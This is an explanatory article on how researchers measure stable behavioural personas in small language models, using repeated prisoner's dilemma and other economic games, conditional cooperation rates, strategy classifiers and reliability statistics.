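# Stable behavioural personas in small language models and how they are measured

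## Small language models, personas and the games that test them

A language model is a program that repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, which lets it produce answers to questions, arguments in a negotiation or moves in a game. Models that play the same game under the same rules often play it differently. One keeps cooperating after the other player defects, while another responds to a single defection by defecting for the rest of the match. Researchers call such a pattern a behavioural persona if it distinguishes one model from others and recurs when they restart the experiment. The term describes a regularity in behaviour, which experimenters can measure without knowing what causes it, and does not imply an inner self.

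Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) make the general case for this approach in *AI Agent Behavioral Science*. They argue that a model, roughly like a brain, makes behaviour possible without determining it, because the prompt, the history of the interaction and the other players also contribute. A score from one prompt and one opponent therefore describes a model in that setting, and it takes further trials to find out how much of the score is due to the model.

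### What counts as small

Researchers measure a model's size in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but no fixed count separates small models from large ones. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) define a small language model as one that runs on consumer machines, or even on a phone, and still performs well. The position paper *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) also requires the model to respond fast enough to be practical for one user. As of 2025, it counts most models below 10 billion parameters as small, but it leaves that number out of the definition because parameter counts go out of date as hardware improves. A survey from the same year, *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), gives a typical range of 1 to 12 billion parameters and includes some models of about 20 billion.

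The limit moves because the memory a model needs depends on how its weights are stored. A parameter stored as a 16-bit number takes two bytes, so the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model fill about 16 gigabytes. Quantisation, which stores the same weights at lower precision, cuts that to about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the model fits on a much cheaper machine. A limit of about 10 billion parameters, with models of 12 to 14 billion at the edge, is therefore a convention, but a convenient one because it includes models that recur in persona research, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

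The main argument for using small language models as agents, which act, observe the effects and adjust, is that they are cheaper to run. According to *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, serving a model of 7 billion parameters takes 10 to 30 times less time, energy and computation than serving one of 70 to 175 billion, and fine-tuning a small model takes only a few hours of GPU time. A model on the user's own machine also works offline and gives the user more control over private data. The paper estimates that specialised small models could handle about 40 to 70 per cent of the language-model calls in three open-source agents. These are advocates' estimates, and NVIDIA, whose research site hosts the correspondence on the paper, sells the chips that run the models. The paper also leaves open the objection that a provider that keeps one large model busy with many users' requests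 spreads its expenses better than the owner of an underused small one.

Small models are also a hard test for any claim of stable behaviour. In *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, Lore and Heydari (2026) study models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and describe this class as less strategically sophisticated and more susceptible to noise than larger models. Raman and colleagues, cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that models below 40 billion parameters typically guessed at random on questions of economic rationality. If they also played games at random, they would have little persona to measure. The result covers test questions and models from 2025 or earlier, so it does not settle how small models play games, but it is a good reason to compare a small model's play with random choice before calling it a persona.

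### How training turns a text predictor into a player

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. This model can continue a text but does not reliably follow a request. Developers then apply supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on inputs paired with the wanted outputs. Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on instructions and good responses to them, and it lets an experimenter state the rules of a game and get a legal move back. It can take little data. Van Duijn and colleagues cite a study in which 1,000 carefully chosen pairs were enough, and read it as support for the view that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining and a style of response from later training. If that is right, the later stages are a natural place to look for the source of a model's persona.

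Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of example answers. The model produces an answer, a grader scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the grader is a second model trained on people's judgements. When an answer is plainly right or wrong, as with code that has to compile, a program can grade it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate grader, because it trains the model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected.

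Updating every weight is expensive, so researchers who alter small models often train an adapter, a small set of added weights, and leave the original ones alone. In the usual method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns stays fixed while training finds a correction to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α is a constant that sets the strength of the correction. The rank r is much smaller than d or k, so training adjusts r(d + k) numbers instead of dk. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 64, that is 524,288 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, or a thirty-second as many. Experimenters can merge the correction into the weights. They can also keep it separate and swap it for another, which makes it easy to give one base model several trained characters.

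### Three meanings of "persona"

A default profile is the persona a model shows when nobody has assigned it a character. For a chatbot, this is usually a helpful assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) compares this assistant with 275 other characters, including an editor and a jester.

An assigned role is a character, trait or occupation that the experimenter writes into the prompt. *The Assistant Axis* grades answers by how fully the model takes on the role. In some answers the model adopts it completely, in some it shows a few of the role's features but still identifies itself as an AI, and in some it ignores or refuses the role. Without a check like this, an experiment may measure the model's default profile and attribute it to the assigned role.

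A trained trait is stored in the model's weights, so it needs no prompt. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained 11 personas, including a sarcastic, a loving and a deliberately malicious one, into Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. For each persona, they wrote about ten first-person statements and had a larger model answer prompts in that character. They then used DPO to train the small model to favour those answers over its own. Finally, they fine-tuned the small model on 12,000 texts in which it described itself or conversed with a copy of itself.

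To see what the training had changed, Maiya and colleagues repeatedly asked each model to adopt one of two traits without naming its choice, and had another model judge from the response which trait it had adopted. They used 25,000 such responses to rank about 150 traits. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before the training to 0.87 after it. The models thus started with partly different default profiles, which the training largely replaced with a shared one. Some of the early disagreement may be noise, however, because the scores were much closer together before training, so small errors could more easily change the rankings.

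Prompts can also conflict with trained traits. In *More Than Just Style*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models of 3 to 8 billion parameters towards either "Thinking" (logic and consistency) or "Feeling" (personal values and empathy), two preferences from the Myers-Briggs typology, and then gave them prompts for the opposite preference. One task asked the model to choose between machines on the basis of a few observed rewards. The unaltered Llama 3.2 3B picked the machine with fewer observations in 74.3 per cent of cases, and its Feeling variant did so in 31.3 per cent. With a Thinking prompt, the figures were 78.6 per cent for the unaltered model and 66.3 per cent for the Feeling variant, which reduced the gap from 43 points to about 12. In another case the opposing prompt reversed the trained tendency, so persistence varies with the task. On a questionnaire, by contrast, prompting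 changed the answers more than training did in all three models with figures for both methods.

Much of this research describes traits with the Big Five, a scheme from human psychology that rates a person on five scales. Openness covers interest in new ideas and experiences, conscientiousness covers order and self-discipline, extraversion covers sociability and energy, agreeableness covers willingness to trust and help others, and neuroticism covers the tendency to worry and have other unpleasant feelings. *Experiences Build Characters* (2026) cites work by Jiang and colleagues in which prompting or fine-tuning gave models measurable profiles on these scales, and human evaluators recognised the differences in the generated text. Agreeableness is the trait most clearly relevant to games of cooperation, but a model that writes agreeably does not necessarily cooperate when it plays.

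### What makes a persona stable

A stable persona must differ between models and recur across runs, opponents and wordings. If every model defects in every round, the behaviour is perfectly consistent but doesn't distinguish one model from another. A difference between two models that reverses when the experimenter rephrases the instructions comes from the wording. Lore and Heydari list sampling noise, hardware and prompt framing among the sources of instability, and only repeated trials under varied conditions can separate these from the model's own contribution.

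Sampling noise depends on a setting called temperature. At each step a model gives every possible next token a score z, and the program that runs it converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose the model's only options are "cooperate" and "defect", and "cooperate" scores one point higher. The probability that the model cooperates is 73 per cent at a temperature (T) of 1, 78 per cent at 0.8 and 88 per cent at 0.5. At 0, the program always takes the top-scoring option.

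At temperature 0, a model that leans slightly towards cooperation makes the same move as one that leans strongly towards it. Repeating an identical game mostly repeats a single observation, so agreement between runs is weak evidence of stability. Lore and Heydari therefore sample at 0.8, with 100 simulations per condition, and use temperature 0 as a check. Sampling at 0.8 shows how strongly a model leans, but it requires many runs.

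### The games

The iterated prisoner's dilemma is the most common game in this work. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and the usual payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Points to the player | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, a player who defects scores 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defecting is therefore better in either case, but if both players defect, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Taking turns exploiting each other is also worse than mutual cooperation, since each player then averages 2.5 points per round.

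Repeating the game changes the calculation because each player can respond to the other's earlier moves. Suppose the game continues after each round with probability δ, and the opponent cooperates until the first defection, then always defects. A player who always cooperates earns an average total of 3/(1 − δ) points. A player who always defects earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation does at least as well when δ is 1/2 or more.

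Cooperation unravels if the players know which round is last. Defection is best in that round whatever came before, so cooperating in the round before it can earn no reward, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Lore and Heydari therefore have their models play ten rounds without telling them the number. They also give the payoffs without naming the game, so that the models cannot simply rely on what their training texts contain about it. With no known end, game theory allows a vast range of equilibria, from constant defection to steady cooperation. This makes the game useful for studying personas, because the payoffs alone do not determine how to play, and two models can play quite differently while both playing defensibly.

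Three other games measure related tendencies.

- **Dictator game.** One player receives a sum of money and decides how much of it to give to a second player, who has no say. Since the second player can neither reward nor punish, whatever the first gives away is a fairly direct measure of generosity.
- **Ultimatum game.** One player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other either accepts the division or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. Offers therefore mix generosity with caution, and rejections show how much a player will give up to refuse an unfair share.
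- **Public goods game.** Each member of a group decides how much of an endowment to pay into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among all members. The multiplier is larger than one but smaller than the number of players, so the group earns most when everybody pays in everything and each individual earns most by paying nothing.

A model that gives generously in the dictator game may still defect in a repeated game, which is a reason to test it with more than one game. Phelps and Russell (2025), for example, tested GPT-3.5, a commercial model of undisclosed size, with both the dictator game and a repeated prisoner's dilemma against opponents that copied its last move (tit-for-tat).

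This line of research goes back to the preprint *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), in which Elif Akata, Lion Schulz and their co-authors had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play ten-round games against one another and against simple fixed strategies. They ran 1,224 games at temperature 0 and reported "persistent behavioral signatures". In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 was unforgiving and always defected after the other player had defected once. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) published the study under the same title in *Nature Human Behaviour*, with human opponents added. The models did well in games that reward self-interest and poorly in games that require coordination. These patterns held up under robustness checks, but GPT-4 played differently when the prompt told it more about its opponent or asked it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. None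 of these models is small. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-4, so the findings serve only as a comparison for models a twentieth of that size or less. GPT-4's unforgiving play is the study's most quoted result, but an overall cooperation rate cannot distinguish it from random defection. Later studies therefore also report conditional cooperation rates, which are the probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round.

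## How moves in a game are turned into a behavioural profile

A repeated game produces a log of both players' moves. Researchers calculate conditional cooperation rates by grouping one player's moves according to what happened in the previous round.

### Four rates from one log

Let C stand for cooperate and D for defect, and write the player's own previous move first and the opponent's second. The four rates are:

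- P(C|CC), the probability that the player cooperates after both players cooperated
- P(C|CD), the same probability after the player cooperated and the opponent defected
- P(C|DC), after the player defected and the opponent cooperated
- P(C|DD), after both defected

To estimate a rate, researchers count the rounds with that outcome and calculate the share after which the player cooperated in the next round. The following 20-round log is invented.

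| Rounds | 1–5 | 6–10 | 11–15 | 16–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | C C C D C | C C D D C | C C C C D | D D C D C |
| Opponent | C C D C C | C D D C C | C D C C C | D D D C C |

Nothing precedes the first round, so 20 rounds give 19 usable moves. In round 3 the model cooperated while the opponent defected, and in round 4 the model defected. That makes one case of CD without cooperation afterwards. The whole log gives these totals:

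| Previous round | Cases | Model cooperated next | Rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 8 | 7 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| CD | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| DC | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.22 |
| DD | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

The standard error measures how far an estimate typically differs from the true rate by chance. For a rate p estimated from n cases, it is √(p(1 − p)/n).

These numbers are easier to interpret alongside the rates of well-known fixed strategies. Win-stay-lose-shift repeats its last move if that move earned 5 or 3 points and switches if it earned 1 or 0. Grim trigger cooperates until the opponent defects once, then defects in every later round.

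| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The invented model comes closest to tit-for-tat. It went back to cooperating in three of the four cases where it had defected against a cooperator, which neither grim trigger nor win-stay-lose-shift would do. But its cooperation rate of 0.33 after mutual defection is based on only three cases, and a model that tossed a coin could easily produce the same rate. Cutting the standard error of P(C|CD) from 0.22 to 0.05 would take 75 cases, or about 19 games like this one.

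The formula also fails at the extremes. If a model defects in three cases out of three, the estimated cooperation rate is 0 and so is its standard error, although a model with a true cooperation rate of 63 per cent would produce that result one time in twenty. The formula also usually makes an estimate look too precise, because moves within a game share a history and so are not independent. A safer method is to play many games, calculate the rate in each, and use the spread between games to estimate the uncertainty.

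The four rates omit the opening move and everything that happened more than one round ago. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) uses five other scores that capture some of this information. A player is "nice" if it is not the first to defect. The other scores measure how readily it forgives, how often it retaliates, how often it defects unprovoked, and how often it copies the opponent's last move. In the invented log, the opponent defects first, so the model counts as nice, and it copies the opponent's previous move in 15 of 19 rounds.

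### Why the opponents must vary

If the partner always cooperates, the strategies always cooperate, tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift and grim trigger all cooperate in every round, so their logs are identical. The only outcome is CC, which leaves no data for calculating the cooperation rates after the other three outcomes. Those rates should be left blank, because a zero would wrongly mean that the model had defected.

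A partner who always defects separates some of these strategies. Always cooperate keeps cooperating, and win-stay-lose-shift alternates between cooperating and defecting, but tit-for-tat and grim trigger both cooperate once and then defect to the end. Only a partner who defects and later returns to cooperation can distinguish the last two, because tit-for-tat will cooperate again and grim trigger will not.

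Random opponents eventually produce all four outcomes, as long as the model itself sometimes defects. Fontana and colleagues had three models play random opponents whose probability of cooperating ranged from 0 to 1, with 100 games of 100 rounds at each level. Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 were forgiving as long as the opponent defected in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds. Llama 3 70B was uncooperative and exploitative unless the opponent always cooperated. These models are all large or of undisclosed size, but the design would suit small models equally well, because it shows how a model's behaviour changes across a range of opponents.

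Random opponents never respond to what the model does, so defecting scores higher in every round, and a model that adapts to this may look like an unconditional defector. A fair set of opponents therefore also includes some that reward cooperation, such as tit-for-tat.

### "Strategic fingerprints" in a tournament

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, call the four rates a model's "strategic fingerprint". They ran seven tournaments with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Six of them started with 24 players, two copies each of ten fixed strategies and two language models. Every player met every other in each of five phases, for 276 matches per phase, and strategies with above-average scores could gain copies in the next phase. Each match had a fixed 10, 25 or 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, and lasted at most 30 rounds. The models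 received the payoffs, the ending probability and the match history in the prompt, and had to give their reasoning before each move. They made nearly 32,000 decisions in all.

GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash played in two tournaments, and GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash played in the other five. Claude 3 Haiku joined them in the last tournament, where the three language models played against a random player and a strategy that tries to infer its opponent's rule. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have not disclosed the sizes of these models, so the results can serve only as a point of comparison for small models.

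| Chance of ending | Model | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | GPT-4o mini | 0.992 | 0.155 | 0.333 | 0.089 |
| 10% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.992 | 0.034 | 0.202 | 0.083 |
| 25% | GPT-4o mini | 0.995 | 0.185 | 0.559 | 0.160 |
| 25% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.981 | 0.017 | 0.128 | 0.122 |
| 75% | GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.167 | no cases | no cases |
| 75% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
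| 10%, last tournament | GPT-4o mini | 0.996 | 0.473 | 0.323 | 0.163 |
| 10%, last tournament | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.992 | 0.091 | 0.159 | 0.151 |
| 10%, last tournament | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.987 | 0.626 | 0.647 | 0.397 |

Conditional rates can distinguish models whose overall cooperation rates are similar. In the 10 per cent tournament, GPT-4o mini cooperated in 87.6 per cent of its moves and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 85.2 per cent. Both almost always continued mutual cooperation, but after an opponent had exploited them, GPT-4o mini cooperated again more than four times as often as Gemini.

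When each round had a 75 per cent chance of being the last, GPT-4o mini cooperated in 95.7 per cent of its moves and Gemini in 2.2 per cent. Gemini's switch to defection fits the incentives, because cooperation needs a continuation probability of at least 1/2 with these payoffs and here it was 1/4. Some of the rates in this tournament are based on very few moves. GPT-4o mini's rate of 0.167 comes from about six cases, and it retaliated in five of them. Two of its other rates are blank because no match continued after it had defected. An average match lasted only 1.33 rounds, so about three-quarters of all moves were opening moves, which the fingerprint omits.

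GPT-4o mini was more cooperative than Gemini in every tournament where both played, which is good evidence that their ordering is stable. The evidence that either model's fingerprint is stable is much weaker. GPT-4o mini's rate of cooperating after being exploited rose from 0.155 in the mixed tournament to 0.473 in the last one, although the chance of the game ending was 10 per cent in both. This 32-point change is larger than the 12-point gap between GPT-4o mini and Gemini in the mixed tournament. The opponents differed between the two tournaments, so a fingerprint pooled over all opponents partly describes the opponents. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once, so the variation between repeat runs is unknown.

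### Classifiers that name a strategy

Researchers can train a classifier to recognise which fixed strategy a sequence of moves most resembles, instead of reporting rates. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) did this for four large models, and *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to three small ones.

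For the later study, the researchers generated 10,000 artificial games of ten rounds against a random opponent. They divided the games equally among four strategies, which were always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift. They flipped 5 per cent of the moves in some games to imitate erratic play. They then trained a long short-term memory network, a neural network that reads a sequence step by step and carries information forward, to identify the strategy used in each game. It was correct in 98.4 per cent of artificial test games with 5 per cent noise. When they applied the network to games played by language models, they accepted a label only if the network gave it a probability of at least 0.9, and they used explicit rules to label some of the remaining games.

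The high accuracy applies only to players that follow one of the four strategies. A model that follows another rule gets one of the four labels or no label. Grim trigger, for instance, is not one of the four, although GPT-4 played much like it in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*.

The 2025 paper's results also contradict its conclusion about Llama 3.1 405B. The results assign 46.5 per cent of the model's games to win-stay-lose-shift, but the conclusion says that it frequently defaults to always defect. The 2026 paper, which analyses baseline games by the same four models, assigns it 45.1 per cent always defect and only 17.8 per cent win-stay-lose-shift. The similarity between the 46.5 and 45.1 per cent figures suggests that the earlier paper mixed up its labels, although the later paper also counts both players in each game instead of one. In the 2025 paper, no strategy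 accounted for more than about a third of any other model's games. The most common strategy was win-stay-lose-shift for GPT-4o (34.1 per cent), always cooperate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (31.7 per cent) and tit-for-tat for Mistral Large (29.9 per cent).

The 2026 study is more informative about small models. Qwen3 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B played 3,600 games of 30 rounds in five languages. Three large commercial models had played 1,800 games of ten rounds.

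| Model | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay-lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 21.2% | 27.4% | 35.6% | 15.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 21.6% | 12.6% | 40.9% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% | 16.4% | 57.0% | 9.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 29.7% | 19.4% | 25.1% | 25.8% |
| Mistral Large | 33.7% | 25.2% | 16.4% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 23.7% | 31.7% | 22.8% | 21.9% |

Huynh and colleagues conclude that the small models reciprocate mainly by copying the opponent's last move (tit-for-tat). The table seems to support this, but the result depends heavily on the method. Tit-for-tat accounted for 42 per cent of cases overall in the main analysis, but for less than 3 per cent at each of the three stakes they checked when they applied strict rules to the small models' moves. Under those rules, always cooperate accounted for between a third and more than half of cases.

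Much of the gap probably comes from games where the opponent gave the model nothing to respond to. Among the large models, 24.4 per cent of the confidently labelled sequences fitted more than one strategy. The most common combination was always defect with tit-for-tat, followed by always cooperate with both tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift. The researchers counted each of these sequences once under every strategy it fitted, so a model that cooperated throughout with a cooperative partner added to the tit-for-tat total. The classifier also could not confidently label up to half of Llama 3.1 8B's games, so the model's 57 per cent covers only the rest.

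The prompts told each player to be cooperative or selfish, in every combination, so these are not default profiles either. A roughly even mix of cooperation and defection may just reflect that half the players received each instruction.

### Language and stakes

The same models played differently in different languages. Among the small models, the always defect strategy had a share of 33.9 per cent in Arabic, 17.7 in Chinese, 14.5 in English, 14.2 in French and 9.6 in Vietnamese. In the baseline games of the four large models, Arabic again had the highest share, at 40.5 per cent, but Vietnamese was second, at 38.6. Language therefore has a large effect, but the effect of a given language can differ between models. Huynh and colleagues suggest that cultural associations in the training data may explain the effect. Differences in how well each model reads the language are at least as plausible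 an explanation, because the cultural one would require Vietnamese to carry different associations in different models.

To vary the stakes, they multiplied every payoff by the same number, which leaves the better move in each situation unchanged. For the small models, the multiplier ranged from 0.01 to 1,000. Qwen3 8B's cooperation rate ranged from roughly a quarter of rounds to about two-thirds, peaking at moderate stakes. Llama 3.1 8B changed its mix of strategies most and Gemma 3 12B least. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.22 between stakes and strategy for Llama, 0.13 for Qwen and 0.10 for Gemma.

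The low multipliers changed the format of the numbers as well as their size. At 0.1 the payoffs became decimals such as 0.2 and 0.6, which could change how a model plays if it handles decimals poorly. In English, the small models' share of always defect fell from 26–29 per cent at multipliers of 0.01 and 0.1 to under 4 per cent at 1 and 10. This drop is consistent with decimals causing some of the defection, but also with a real response to stakes. Using only whole numbers, such as 2, 20 and 200, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

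Huynh and colleagues also compare the models with a simulated population of 100 players who tend to copy more successful ones. When payoffs are multiplied by 10, the simulation predicts that 97 per cent of players will always defect, whereas the share among the large language models was about 18 per cent. This contrast is less striking than it looks, because the chance of copying a better player in the simulation depends on the difference in payoffs, so multiplying them by ten also makes selection ten times stronger. A single model choosing its next move isn't subject to this selection.

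### How much of a score belongs to the model

Steady play in a single game is easy to mistake for a stable persona. Gemma 3 12B settled on a policy within the first two rounds and kept to it for the rest of the game, so a single game would have made it look very consistent. But when the researchers repeated the same condition, its results varied more from run to run than those of the other two small models, at every level of stakes.

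The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures consistency across runs. It is the share of all variation in a score that comes from differences between models:

ICC = between-model variance / (between-model variance + within-model variance)

Suppose several models each play many runs, and the score is the cooperation rate. If the between-model variance is 0.04 and the within-model variance is 0.01, the intraclass correlation is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8. The standard deviation is 20 percentage points between the models' true averages and 10 between runs of the same model.

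The between-model variance needs a small correction for noise between runs. If each model plays ten runs, this noise adds 0.01/10 = 0.001 to the variance of the models' averages, so an observed variance of 0.041 means a true variance of 0.04. Averaging also makes the comparison more reliable, raising the ratio of true between-model variance to observed variance from 0.8 for single runs to 0.04/0.041, or about 0.98, for averages of ten runs.

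The intraclass correlation depends on which models the researcher includes, so a high value does not prove that a persona is strong. If the models are more alike, with a between-model variance of only 0.005, the same noise gives a value of 0.33. A temperature of 0 also pushes the value towards 1, because repeated runs of the same model then barely differ.

The share of variance due to the model also depends on what changes between runs. If rewording the prompt shifts each model's score differently and adds a variance of 0.03, that share falls from 0.8 to 0.04/(0.04 + 0.03 + 0.01) = 0.5.

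### Separating a persona from an artefact

A score can also be perfectly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. In both studies by Huynh and colleagues, "Option A" always meant defect in the prisoner's dilemma. A model that chose A in 70 per cent of rounds regardless of its meaning would appear to defect 70 per cent of the time, or 30 per cent if the experimenter swapped the labels. The average of 50 per cent is a better estimate of how often the model defects, and the 40-point difference measures its preference for the label. Such preferences are a realistic concern because *Playing games with Large language models* (2025) found that models' choices were often strongly biased even when the prompt asked for random ones.

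The order of the players needs the same treatment. In the 2025 study, the player that the prompt called "Agent 1" tended towards the always-defect strategy, while "Agent 2" used a wider range of strategies. The game was symmetrical, so the payoffs don't explain this difference.

A model's moves can also be misclassified if it misreads the payoffs. Huynh and colleagues stated the payoffs as penalties, so lower scores were better. If both players chose A, each received 6, and if both chose B, each received 2. If they chose differently, the one who chose A received 0 and the other received 10. Choosing A was therefore defection. But a model that mistakes the penalties for rewards still faces a valid prisoner's dilemma, in which A is cooperation. If that model tries to cooperate, it will choose A and be recorded as defecting.

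Huynh and colleagues suspected that Claude 3.5 Haiku was maximising its penalties, as if they were rewards, when it played in Vietnamese at the lowest stakes. In their 2025 paper, they also rank the numbers as rewards in the methods section but treat them as penalties in the results. To catch this error, an experimenter can state the same game once in rewards and once in penalties. An experimenter can also add a game in which cooperation gives the better payoff whatever the other player does. A model that still defects in that game is probably not responding to the payoffs.

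Comprehension questions test understanding more directly. In every round of three 100-round games, Fontana and colleagues asked their models about the rules (such as the lowest possible payoff), past rounds (such as a player's move in round 5) and the current state (such as a player's total score). The models answered most types of question with 80 to 100 per cent accuracy. Llama 2 had been bad at adding up the scores itself under an earlier prompt, so the final version included running totals. The researchers also tested how much of the history to show by pairing Llama 2 with an opponent that always defects, against which the only sensible response is to defect too.

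A model can answer comprehension questions correctly and still not use the information when it moves. It can also make a mistake that the standard questions don't cover. In one game with a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, Gemini cooperated after calculating that the match would last four rounds on average, three times the true figure. Small models need their own comprehension checks, since a prompt that works for a model with 70 billion parameters may not work for one with 8 billion.

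Sometimes a model gives no valid move. Suppose it returns 60 cooperations, 20 defections and 20 unreadable answers. Its cooperation rate is 75 per cent if the researcher drops the invalid answers, and 60 per cent if they are counted as defections. Repeating the request until a valid move appears may introduce a different bias, because the model may fail more often in some situations than in others. Researchers should therefore report the number of invalid answers for each model, broken down by the outcome of the previous round.

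Differences in temperature can also make models appear to behave differently. Huynh and colleagues ran GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku at 1.0 but Mistral Large at 0.3, following each company's defaults. In the earlier example of a model that scores "cooperate" one point higher, the probability of cooperating would rise from 73 per cent at 1.0 to 97 per cent at 0.3. Mistral Large responded least to the stakes, which the researchers call "strategic inertia", but its lower temperature may partly explain this. Researchers comparing models should test them all at the same temperature, then repeat the test at others.

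The wording of a prompt can change how a model plays a game, even when the model understands the game. *Playing games with Large language models* reports that outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma shift between cooperative and competitive depending on prompt design. Willis, Du and Leibo (2025) asked models to write complete strategies instead of single moves, and the prompt's format still affected whether aggressive or cooperative strategies did better. Putting the game inside a story is another such change to the prompt.

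### Prediction as a test

A profile that captures something stable should predict choices that the researcher did not use to build it. Za, Panos and Čuhel tested this on seven frontier models in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, as part of a study of more than 200,000 decisions. They observed a model in 5 to 10 calibration scenarios and then forecast its behaviour in others. The forecasts had an average R² of 0.51 and a maximum of 0.70.

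R² compares the errors of a forecast with those of always guessing the average:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average)

A perfect forecast scores 1, and one no better than guessing the average scores 0. A score of 0.51 means the squared errors are 49 per cent of those from guessing the average, so the typical error is about 70 per cent as large. If cooperation rates in the held-out scenarios have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the forecast typically misses by about 14 points. This is a useful result from so few scenarios, but much of the variation in cooperation remains unexplained.

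A forecast can be accurate even if the models have no personas. If every model cooperates in one scenario and defects in another, a forecaster can score well by learning only about the scenarios. The fairest baseline is a forecast calibrated on a different model, and only improvement over that baseline is evidence of a persona. There is good reason to expect some improvement among frontier models, because Za and colleagues found that the same instruction to be "rational" pushed different model families in opposite directions. The same comparison works for any other predictor, including a questionnaire score.

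The held-out scenarios also need to differ from the calibration ones in ways that could change a model's behaviour. Gemini's fingerprint from the tournament with a 10 per cent chance of ending would predict cooperation after mutual cooperation 99 per cent of the time. That prediction would be close when the chance of ending was 25 per cent, where the observed rate was 98 per cent, but completely wrong at 75 per cent, where the rate was 0. For GPT-4o mini, the same forecast would hold in all three tournaments.

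Small models may be harder to predict. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred models' beliefs from their answers to questions about probability, then used those beliefs to predict held-out decisions. The most capable models came close to a simple rule of acting once the inferred belief passed a threshold. Less capable models' decisions still moved in the expected direction, but the relationship was weak and noisy. The study ranks models by a capability index, not parameter count, and does not test personas in games. But if small models behave like the less capable models in the study, 5 to 10 scenarios may be too few to calibrate a forecast for them, and a failed forecast would not be enough to show that a model has no persona.

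## The profiles small models show when given no personality

The most direct evidence on small models' default profiles comes from Lore and Heydari, who had two copies of the same model play their ten-round prisoner's dilemma. They tested Qwen 2.5 7B, Falcon 3 7B, Granite 3.3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The prompt never gave the players a personality, and it described the game either neutrally or in one of five social settings, such as business or a team.

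### Instability in four small models

For each model and setting, Lore and Heydari calculated the share of players who cooperated in each round, averaged over 100 games. They fitted a smooth curve to the ten averages and measured the typical distance between the averages and the curve (the root-mean-square error). This score is 0 if cooperation stayed level or changed smoothly during the game, and high if it jumped up and down from one round to the next.

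In a second version of each experiment, the players exchanged one-sentence messages before every move. The messages carried no penalty and were not binding, and the prompt told players to treat them with caution. Exchanging messages significantly lowered the score in 17 of the 24 combinations of model and setting, and significantly raised it in none. The table averages each model's scores over the six settings.

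| Model | No messages | With messages | No messages, a few words changed | No messages, thoroughly reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

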